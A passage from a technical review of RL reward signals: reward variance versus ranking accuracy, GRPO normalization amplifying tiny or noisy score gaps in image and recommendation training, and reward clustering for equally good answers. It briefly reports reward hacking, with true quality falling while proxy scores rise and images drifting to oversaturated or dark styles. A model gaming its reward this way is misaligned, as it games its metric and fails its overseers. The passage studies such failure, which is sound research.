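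The spiked model's errors are nearly harmless. Every misordered answer scores below the policy's initial average, so policy gradient does not favour any of them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, classifies such errors as benign. But the spike could just as easily be on the worst answer. A reward model that scores the worst of the 100 answers at 1 and ranks the other 99 correctly near zero is 98% accurate, yet policy gradient would quickly lead to the worst answer.

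Accuracy over all pairs therefore determines neither how fast a policy changes nor whether it improves. In its detailed form, the theorem states that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly. It does not indicate how common either kind is, so it does not show that inaccurate reward models tend to be good teachers, as the researchers acknowledge. Ordinary reward models make errors throughout their range, including among the answers they score highest. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) summarizes the work as establishing that variance matters more than accuracy, which is more than the proof supports.

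Multiplying the faint model's scores by T would fix it, so the example may seem contrived. But a reward model can use its full range and still be flat for a particular policy, like the earlier one that only separates fluent answers from gibberish. Putting all reward models on a scale from −1 to 1 would not reveal this problem.

This idea is behind another of the group's theorems, that the best reward model depends on the policy. Take two good answers, y* and z*, and two reward models, one with a spike at y* and the other with a spike at z*. Suppose policy P writes y* fairly often but z* with a probability of at most 1/T², and policy Q does the reverse. Both start with the same average true value. With the spike at y*, P makes the required gain within a fixed time, while Q needs a time that grows in proportion to T. With the spike at z*, Q is faster, so no single ranking of reward models can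 be right for both policies.

### Seven signals for one policy

For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a stand-in for the true value. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts that came with the policy's own answers rather than answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a compressed copy of ArmoRM that kept all its rankings but multiplied its scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts.

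The training algorithm was RLOO, a plain policy gradient method that uses the rewards of the other answers to the same prompt as the baseline. Here each prompt had two answers, so each answer's advantage was its reward minus the other's. "On-policy" accuracy in the table is measured on pairs of answers written by the initial policy.

| Reward signal | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
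|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed copy raised the true value significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even ArmoRM did worse than one of its imitations in the first couple of epochs. Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, the gain in true value after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy, and 0.940 with an average of variance and accuracy.

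The researchers collected ten answers to each of 500 prompts and put the signals on a common scale by rescaling each to have a variance of 1 over all 5,000 answers. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the variation in scores is between answers to the same prompt. The other 37% is between prompts, and RLOO cannot learn from that part because it only compares answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, RLOO can learn from only about 26% of the variation.

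The compressed copy thus amounts to the true reward switched off for half the prompts. Multiplying all its scores by a constant would not restore the balance between the two halves, but dividing each group's scores by their spread, as GRPO does, largely would. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that scaling up rewards did not change the trends. They point out that scaling amplifies the noise in a gradient estimate along with the signal.

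The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999 by the figures in the table, so we can't tell from these models which property helped. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the compressed copy, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The copy proves that accuracy is not enough, but it gives little evidence of how often reward models in ordinary use have this problem.

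The group also repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, in four versions. The table gives the correlation of each property with the gain in true value after one epoch.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, initial fine-tuning on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
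| Pythia-1B, another model as true value | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards rescaled to equal average variance | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

With six reward models, a correlation of 0.4 could easily arise by chance. The combined measure did best every time, but only slightly in the version with fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, where the five trained reward models had similar variances. In the last version, the researchers divided each reward model's scores by their average spread within prompts, which removed most of the differences in sharpness. Accuracy then predicted the gain better than the original variance did, as expected if sharpness had been part of the cause.

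### A lead that lasted a few epochs

The advantage of the sharper imitations over ArmoRM was temporary. With longer training on an imitation, the true value levelled off sooner and could even fall because of reward hacking. An epoch in these experiments covers only half of the training prompts, so the correlations describe a very early stage. Accurate reward models also tended to raise the true value with less KL divergence. At a given true value, a policy trained on a perfectly accurate signal had stayed closer to its starting point. An engineer who can run only a few updates might therefore prefer a sharper reward model, whereas one who limits the distance from the starting policy has more reason to prefer an accurate one.

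A rough calculation shows why accuracy and sharpness should both matter. When optimization is weak, the KL-penalized optimum raises the average true value by about Cov(r, v)/β, where r is the reward and v is the true value. The covariance is the correlation between r and v times their standard deviations, so it is small if either the correlation or the spread of the rewards is small. An on-policy accuracy of 66.0% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 if the scores follow a bell curve. The covariance for the sharpest imitation is then 0.48 × √(0.630 × 0.256), or about 0.19. For ArmoRM it is 0.256, which suggests that ArmoRM should have led from the start, so sharpness may not fully explain the imitations' early lead.

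Another possible reason, offered by Shang and colleagues, is that some errors help. In the simplest setting they analyze, the logit of answer y, the raw score that softmax converts into a probability, grows at the rate π(y)·(r(y) − V), where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward. An answer that is likely and slightly better than average can therefore gain probability faster than an excellent but rare one.

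Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer (value 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 30% of the time, and a worthless one (0) 69% of the time. The average value is 0.19. If the policy is trained on the true value, the excellent answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.81, or 0.008, while the mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.30 × 0.41, or 0.123, which is 15 times as fast. If the mediocre answer reaches 98% and the other two are at 1% each, the reward variance drops from 0.082 to 0.005, and the policy is nearly stuck. The paper proves that such a stall can last arbitrarily long.

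Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of 0. Its initial variance is only 0.010, about an eighth of the variance under the true value, but the excellent answer is now the only one that gains probability. Variance at the start of training, which the Pythia experiments measured, can therefore be a poor guide to what happens later. For the same reason, Shang and colleagues warned against giving partial credit when the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones. They also designed versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much each error harms policy gradient. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

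### The sharpest public reward model

In further experiments, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and, as the theory predicts, produced the largest increase in its own score. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers. For the Pythia-2.8B policy, it ranked about 64% of pairs correctly, and training raised its score by 0.583 and the true value by 0.094. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B ranked about 74% of pairs correctly, and training with it raised its score by only 0.288 but the true value by 0.167. High reward variance therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain in true value, and a reward model can even have high variance because it gives different scores to equally good answers.

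The best of the four reward models varied with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was best for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, even though it scored only 74.5 on RewardBench, compared with 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for the version of Llama-3.2-1B that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

Variance does not explain all of these results. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance of the four reward models, 0.405, but produced the largest gain in true value, 0.176. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the same on-policy accuracy (70.0%) and a higher variance, 0.528, but its gain was only 0.148. The order was the same with GRPO in place of RLOO. Something other than average variance and average accuracy must have made the difference, possibly which answers each reward model got wrong.

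### Attempts to raise the variance

The 2025 paper left open how to train reward models that produce more variance. Later work has mostly looked for variance elsewhere in the training process. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) deals with rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. With such rewards, most prompts have near-zero variance because they are too easy or too hard for the policy, and a small group in between supplies most of the signal. The method gives the prompts in that group more attempts. Its analysis uses Var^(−1/3) as an estimate of training time, although Razin's group had proved only that this is a lower bound, up to a constant.

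*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark in which experts have written a checklist of criteria for each question. The usual reward is a weighted average of all the criteria. Averaging evens out the scores, since an answer that does well on accuracy may do badly on completeness. The paper reports a variance of 0.10 for the averaged reward, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for single groups of criteria such as accuracy or communication quality.

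When Lan and colleagues trained on one group of criteria at a time, the final score rose from 0.690 to 0.716 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 0.762 to 0.788 for a 14-billion-parameter one. They attribute the gains to higher reward variance. However, they used GRPO's training objective, which cancels any uniform shrinkage of the rewards. Higher variance could still have helped by making the scores less sensitive to noise in the judge, but the gains may also have come from concentrating on one kind of criterion at a time.

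### The same reward models in best-of-n and PPO

The faint reward model is not a problem for best-of-n. If a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, the highest-scoring of n answers is also the best of them. Razin and colleagues include this short proof to show that how much accuracy matters depends on the optimizer.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses directly. To test best-of-n, a language model called Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's score on the paper's benchmark, described earlier, and the average result of its choices was 0.87.

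They also trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 different reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the nine sets of tasks used to evaluate this training. The two right-hand columns below use different tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, with training prompts that matched PPO's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
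| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest scores on the benchmark and under best-of-n, but with PPO they barely improved on the starting policy. Among the nine matched models, benchmark scores had almost no relationship to PPO results. The model that scored 68.7 on the benchmark produced a PPO result of 59.8, while one that scored 55.6 produced 60.7, the best of all. Very low benchmark scores were still useful for spotting bad reward models, since the deliberately poor ones did badly with both best-of-n and PPO.

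Malik and colleagues give two reasons for the failures under PPO. A reward model may come from a different lineage than the policy, as the Llama-based ones did, or it may have been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The difference in prompts caused two Tulu-based models to fall behind, though less severely, and these models were not especially good at best-of-n either. The researchers reran the Llama-based models with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap.

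Neither reason fully explains how a mismatch harms training. Best-of-n and PPO started from the same Tulu model, so the Llama-based reward models were evidently good at choosing among the policy's initial answers. They may have ranked these answers well but scored them too similarly, as the variance argument would suggest, or PPO may soon have led the policy to write answers that they scored inaccurately. The reported PPO results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that improved a lot before deteriorating should have had a higher score. This somewhat favours slow learning as the explanation, but the comparison did not test whether reward variance was the cause.

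Malik and colleagues consider the benchmark a good guide to choosing an existing reward model for best-of-n. For PPO, they advise engineers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on a model from their own policy's lineage.

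## Image generators trained on nearly identical scores

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. This keeps learning from slowing down when the scores are close together, but it enlarges errors as much as real differences. That matters especially in text-to-image training, where reward models give almost the same score to every image made from one prompt.

The image generators in this section turn random noise into a picture over a few dozen steps. To train them with GRPO, engineers add randomness to each step, so that one prompt yields a group of different pictures. A reward model then scores each picture. Common choices are CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches the prompt, and HPS, which predicts human preferences.

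Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, compare two groups of four CLIP scores:

| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages without division | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | 0.0112 | −0.015, −0.005, +0.005, +0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | 0.0011 | −0.0015, −0.0005, +0.0005, +0.0015 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

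The gaps in the second group are ten times smaller, but GRPO computes the same advantages for both groups. Adding a constant of 0.0001 to the standard deviation would shrink the second group's advantages by only about 8%.

Suppose the scores in the table are exact, and the reward model adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each. In the first group, the errors would reverse the order of two neighbouring images about once in 5,000 cases. In the second group, they would do so 36% of the time, and would even put the worst image above the best 14% of the time.

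The division changes how much each group counts in training. It leaves the ratio of signal to noise within each group unchanged, because it scales both equally. *ViRA* proves that the average squared advantage is exactly 1 in every group whose scores are not all equal, so in a batch with nine groups like the narrow one and one like the wide one, the narrow groups supply 90% of the total squared advantage. Without the division, they would supply about 8%. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) gives the general rule that a small error of fixed size in the scores disturbs the normalized advantages more as the group's spread shrinks.

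Random errors partly cancel over many updates, but a consistent bias adds up. Suppose a reward model scores dark pictures 0.001 too high, and a group contains four dark pictures and four light ones that are otherwise equal. Before division by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are +0.0005 for the dark pictures and −0.0005 for the light ones, which even a weak KL penalty can outweigh. The division turns them into +1 and −1, and the same push towards darkness recurs on every similar prompt.

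### Higher scores and worse pictures

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of drift from an experiment in which they trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts. The generator made eight pictures per prompt, all from the same initial noise, which probably made them more alike. With HPSv2, a version of HPS, as the reward model, the score kept rising, but the pictures became severely oversaturated around step 160. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the score also rose while the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

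Wang and colleagues call the cause an "illusory advantage". The reward model gives tightly clustered scores, dividing by their small standard deviation σ scales the gradient by 1/σ, and the generator optimizes for trivial differences. Training with HPSv2, which had the smaller spread within groups, went wrong sooner, as this explanation predicts. But two reward models are too few to establish a pattern, and they may differ in how biased they are.

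The evidence that the pictures got worse is mainly sample images. The researchers also tested the models on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. It agreed with the majority of five human judges 83% of the time. Training on HPSv2 lowered the benchmark score from 61.3 to 58.8, but training on UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6 despite the dark style. Both trained models also scored slightly above the original on three automatic measures of image quality not used in training. These measures may share the reward models' biases, or the tested versions may come from before the worst damage.

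### Win rates instead of scores

*Pref-GRPO* replaces the scores with comparisons. A judge model, UnifiedReward-Think, picks the better picture in each pair. Eight pictures make 28 pairs, and each picture's reward is its *win rate*, the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. GRPO then normalizes the win rates as it would any other reward.

The table includes a control in which the researchers kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. GenEval is another benchmark of whether pictures match their prompts, and PickScore is one of the quality measures not used in training.

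| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |
| The same, with 10% of verdicts flipped | 67.92 | 70.12 | 22.90 |

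Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1, which increases the variance within a group. This cannot be the whole explanation, since GRPO divides by the spread whatever its size. Converting either group of CLIP scores above into win rates gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which GRPO normalizes to the same advantages as before, −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A judge that picked the winner of each pair at random would also produce full-sized advantages, unless all the win rates happened to be equal.

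Win rates limit the influence of outliers. If one of eight pictures scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is about +2.65 with raw scores but +1.53 with win rates. This may be why the control substantially reduced the dark drift, even though it kept UnifiedReward's ranking of every pair. The size of the score gaps, not only the ranking of the pictures, must have contributed to the drift.

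On UniGenBench, however, *Pref-GRPO* beat training on UnifiedReward's scores by 5.8 points, and the control gained only 0.7 of them. The rest came with the pairwise judge, which may simply rank similar pictures more accurately. Wang and colleagues consider the switch to relative comparisons the key to stability. The sample images support that explanation for the drift, but the benchmark results suggest that the judge mattered more.

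The test with flipped verdicts shows that the method tolerates random mistakes, but not what would happen with a judge that consistently favours dark pictures. The comparisons also make the rewards slower to compute. With eight pictures per prompt, computing them took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with sixteen it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

### Giving large gaps more weight

Sun and colleagues found the same lack of variance in CLIP and HPS-v2.1, whose scores for similar pictures are too close together to separate them well. They suggest filtering out prompts with low reward variance, using more discriminating reward models, and changing the division. Their own method changes the division.

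They first drop the division by the group's standard deviation, which leaves each picture's deviation d from the group's average score. The narrow group's advantages are then a tenth of the wide group's, but Sun and colleagues consider this too weak a separation between signal and noise. They therefore raise the deviations to a power:

advantage = sign(d) · |d|^(1 + γ),

where γ is a positive number. With γ = 1, the tenfold difference between the two groups becomes a hundredfold one, and the nine narrow groups in the earlier batch supply less than 0.1% of the total squared advantage. Finally, the method divides all advantages by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, so that training does not depend on the units of the reward.

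The researchers compared this *super-linear advantage shaping* with DanceGRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators and keeps the usual division. Both methods used a combination of CLIP and HPS-v2.1 as the reward.

| Generator and benchmark | Before training | DanceGRPO | Super-linear shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
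| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

For FLUX.1-dev, the stronger generator, the new method mostly avoided damage and improved little on the original model. It still left the generator slightly worse on long prompts than before training, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the short prompts in the training data. We can't tell how much of the benefit came from the power and how much from the change of scale, because DanceGRPO is the only rival method in these comparisons.

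Raising scores to a power also relies on large gaps being trustworthy. This super-linear shaping suppresses small random errors, but if a reward model scores a bad picture much higher than the others, it increases that picture's relative influence. It helps with noise in a flat signal but could make a sharp, inaccurate signal more harmful.

### One vote out of forty

Group normalization can have the same effect on language models when the reward is a fraction. Li, Jiang and colleagues (*Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, 2026) trained models to answer Reddit requests for film recommendations. The model writes eight lists of 20 titles for each request, and GRPO compares the titles at each position across the lists. Each request had replies from about five people on average. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people and gives a title a reward of 1 if that person named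 it and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore depends heavily on who is picked, so a natural alternative is the share of all responders who named the title.

Suppose 40 people replied, and at some position only one of the eight lists has a title that anyone named. If one person named it, the rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros. Dividing by the standard deviation (computed with 7 rather than 8 in the denominator) gives advantages of +2.47 and −0.35. If all 40 named it, the rewards are 1 and seven zeros, and the advantages are the same. With n responders, the division can make one vote count as much as n votes.

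This cannot happen with rewards of 0 and 1. In a group of eight with at least one of each, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

In one run with the averaged reward, a Llama-3.2-3B model broke down after about 850 steps. Its KL divergence from the starting policy rose from 0.6 to 47, and its outputs grew from 150 to more than 400 tokens. A run that used one responder's votes and the same division stayed stable. Recommendation quality under the averaged reward also stayed stable when Li and colleagues divided by the standard deviation over the batch, although the KL divergence still jumped at times.

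The researchers call the amplification "a worst case, not a typical outcome". They trained another model, Qwen3.5-2B, three times with the averaged reward and group normalization, adding small rewards and a cap to control the length of the lists. The model did about as well as it did with their preferred reward. One of the three runs still had a brief spike in KL divergence, to 392, and they evaluated it at an earlier checkpoint. Both the model and the length control differed from the failed run, so the comparison does not show which of them prevented a breakdown.

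Amplification can also do damage without a breakdown. In another experiment, Li and colleagues averaged votes from increasing numbers of responders and measured recall, the percentage of titles named by people that the model also listed. Requests with many responders came up more often in this training.

| Responders averaged | Recall with one fixed scale | Recall with each group's own scale |
|---|---|---|
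| 1 | 23.52 | 24.00 |
| 2 | 24.00 | 24.26 |
| 4 | 24.67 | 24.65 |
| All | 24.86 | 23.68 |

A less noisy reward produced a better model when the scale was fixed, but with group normalization the benefit disappeared once the average included everyone. This is probably because averaging over more people allows smaller gaps between rewards, which dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges. The problem disappeared when every request was equally likely. The final method, ReMaRk, gives a reward of 1 if any responder named the title and 0 if nobody did, which pools the replies but keeps the standard deviation within bounds.

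### Whether to divide at all

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that drops both the division by the standard deviation and a separate division by the length of each answer. In a test on mathematics questions, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, but because it makes both changes at once, the test is weak evidence about the effect of dropping the standard deviation.

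*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages are, up to a constant factor, the same as those of RLOO, the method used in the Pythia experiments. Dropping the division therefore also makes learning slow again on flat prompts.

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ in which prompts they weight most. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO with large groups weights a small improvement in a prompt's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 for a prompt that the policy gets right half the time and about 10 for one that it gets right 1% of the time. Dr. GRPO weights all prompts equally. Both objectives are highest when the policy gets every prompt right.

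Dropping the division also weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that advantages shrink by a factor of up to nearly 3 in groups of 8 and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. For the narrow group of CLIP scores, the factor is about 900. An engineer who drops the division for an image generator without retuning the KL penalty might therefore see almost no learning.

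*Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan driving routes, solves this by dividing by a fixed constant instead of each group's own standard deviation, though the change was meant to fix the opposite of the problem with images. Groups that included unsafe driving had widely spread rewards, so dividing by their standard deviation weakened the updates that mattered most for safety.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the batch keeps the overall size of updates steady and, as *ViRA* notes, preserves the ratio between any two advantages. Groups with tiny score gaps then have little influence, whether those gaps are noisy or accurate. With the compressed copy of ArmoRM, for example, the prompts with shrunken scores would have almost no influence, even though their rankings are perfect.

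Experiments do not clearly favour either option. With the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, Li and colleagues found that group normalization raised recall over batch scaling by 0.69 points for ReMaRk's reward and 0.58 for the averaged one. For ReMaRk's reward, the difference vanished at 4 and 9 billion parameters. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. A variant without either division reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. Its average lead was smaller than the gap between its two runs. These results are weak evidence about image generators, because right-or-wrong rewards and small groups keep the standard deviation from becoming tiny.

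The division can also affect where training ends up when an output's reward depends on the other outputs in its group, as a win rate does. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studied a bonus for diverse answers and calculated that the division shifts the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19. Trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the prediction.

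Whether group normalization helps an image generator depends on how often the reward model correctly ranks pictures with nearly equal scores. If the ranking is usually right, normalization speeds up learning from small but real differences, but if it is right little more than half the time, normalization mostly amplifies noise. Neither *Pref-GRPO* nor the work on super-linear shaping reports this accuracy in its main experiments, although engineers could estimate it by having people compare pictures from the groups with the closest scores.

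## Reward models that separate equally good answers

With images, the problem was that group normalization enlarged tiny score gaps. Reward models for text can also give equally good answers very different scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The tournament had several winners, since it included doubles, and any of their names is a correct answer. The table shows how Skywork V1, a leading reward model, scored seven names. It also shows the advantages, calculated for this report, in a GRPO group that contains each name once.

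| Answer | Title won | Skywork V1 score | GRPO advantage from the score | GRPO advantage from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | +1.39 | +0.63 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | +1.34 | +0.63 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | +0.52 | +0.63 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | −0.81 | −1.58 |
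| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | −0.87 | +0.63 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | −1.20 | −1.58 |

The correct answers score from −1.3 for Djokovic to −19.3 for Farah, and Farah scores below Sock, who won nothing that year. GRPO would make both men's doubles champions less likely, and would penalize Farah slightly more than Sock. At the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1, the gap of 18 between Djokovic and Farah would multiply the odds of naming Djokovic rather than Farah by about 66 million.

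### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two answers scores higher by more than a tolerance ε. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good answers have scores within ε of each other. *Oversensitivity* is one minus specificity.

The full example has six winners and two wrong names, which make 12 unequal pairs and 16 equal ones (15 pairs of winners and the pair of wrong names). ArmoRM gave the winners scores of 0.084, 0.074, 0.048, 0.042, 0.032 and 0.031, and the wrong names 0.035 and 0.031. With a tolerance of 0.008, it separated 7 of the 12 unequal pairs correctly (a discriminative ability of 58%) and treated 3 of the 16 equal pairs as equal (a specificity of 19%). With a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%.

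Ordinary ranking accuracy combines the two properties. Every pair is either equal or unequal, and a reward model gets it right by reproducing the tie or the order. With no tolerance,

accuracy = (share of unequal pairs) × discriminative ability + (share of equal pairs) × specificity.

A reward model that ranked all six winners above both wrong names, but gave all eight names different scores, would have an accuracy of 43% (12 of 28 pairs). It would score 100% on most benchmarks because they contain no pairs of equally good answers.

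The second term matters only if some answers are equally good. If value varied continuously, no two answers would be equal, and accuracy would be the same as discriminative ability. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that people can perceive only a limited number of quality levels, so many answers share a level. This is plausible for Wimbledon champions, though someone might argue that a name the reader recognizes is a better answer. Deciding which differences are too small to count is much harder for essays or advice.

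### Why a perfect ranking is still oversensitive

Suppose the answers to a prompt are either good or bad. Bad answers have an average score of 0 and good ones an average of 10, and each answer's score also shifts by up to 5 points for reasons unrelated to quality, such as tone. In symbols,

r = s·u + d + η,

where u is the quality level (a whole number), s is the distance between levels (10 here), d is a constant and η is the shift, which is always smaller than s/2. Two shifts can together close less than 10 points, so every good answer still outscores every bad one, and discriminative ability is 100%. But two good answers get the same score only if their shifts are identical. If the shifts vary continuously, that has a probability of zero, so with no tolerance specificity is zero too.

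A tolerance helps only partly. If two good answers score 14 and 6 and a bad one scores −2, both gaps are 8 points, so any tolerance that treats the good answers as equal also treats the weaker good answer and the bad one as equal. If all shifts in the allowed range are equally likely and ε is in units of s, specificity is ε(2 − ε) and discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2. Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where specificity is 89%, discriminative ability is 78%, and the average is 83%.

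A threshold does better. If every score above 5 becomes 1 and every other score becomes 0, the three answers get 1, 1 and 0, and both measures reach 100%. But the threshold's position matters. A threshold of 10, in the middle of the good answers, would give different rewards to half of all pairs of good answers. Discriminative ability would fall to 50%, and GRPO would treat those false differences like real ones.

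The shifts may also be large enough to reverse some pairs. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the raw scores order 92% of unequal pairs correctly and 8% incorrectly. With the threshold at 5, 71% are ordered correctly, 2.5% are ordered incorrectly, and the remaining 27% are tied. Specificity rises from 0 to 73%. Much of the loss in discriminative ability therefore comes from ties, which give the policy less information but don't mislead it. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that, under bell-curve noise with two quality levels, the midpoint threshold gives a higher average of the two measures than the raw scores do at any tolerance below s.

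None of this proves that oversensitivity makes a policy worse. As long as every shift is below s/2, the highest-scoring answer is a good one, so a policy that maximizes the score loses variety but not quality. Harm in practice depends on the paper's further assumption that the shifts are easier to learn than quality. A policy can learn a favoured tone long before it learns to solve harder problems. The shifts may also exceed s/2 once the policy writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

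### Clustering the scores

Nobody knows in advance where the thresholds should be. The paper's method, *reward clustering*, estimates them for each group of answers without retraining the reward model. It scores every answer again several times with *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network in each pass (2% here, over four passes). The spread of the repeated scores gives each answer a standard deviation σ. For two answers with a score difference of d, the probability that their rewards differ by less than Δ is

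P = Φ((Δ − d)/v) − Φ((−Δ − d)/v), with v = √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The algorithm then merges answers into clusters, starting with the most similar, and keeps a cluster only if P exceeds a cut-off p* for every pair in it. Finally, it ranks the clusters by average score and gives them consecutive whole numbers as rewards. Answers in the same cluster get the same reward, so group normalization can't enlarge small differences between them.

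For Skywork V1, Δ was 10 and p* was 0.8. With these settings, and assuming a σ of 2 for each of the seven Wimbledon scores, two answers count as equivalent if their scores differ by less than about 7.6. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh form the upper cluster, and the other four names form the lower one. GRPO gives the upper cluster an advantage of +1.15 and the lower one −0.87. This removes the unjustified gap between Hsieh and Djokovic, but it also gives the men's doubles champions the same advantage as the wrong names, and Cabal's advantage is lower than before. Clustering can remove an unjustified gap only if the gap is small compared with Δ.

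The researchers chose Δ and p* using just 13 handwritten prompts, whose answers they had sorted into classes of equal value. The best Δ was 10 for both Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM, so Δ has to be tuned for each new reward model. Dropout is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty in a network trained without it, as most reward models are. In a separate test, varying the number of passes from 3 to 12 made almost no difference. But clustering raised Skywork V1's specificity by only about one point in that test, compared with ten in the main results, so the test provides little evidence about how many passes are enough. The extra passes made GRPO training about 15% slower.

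### Prompts with several right answers

RewardBench 2 tests for this problem in a category called Ties, which has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues check whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is wider than the range of scores among the correct answers. They include the second test because they want training to push more strongly towards correctness than towards one particular correct answer.

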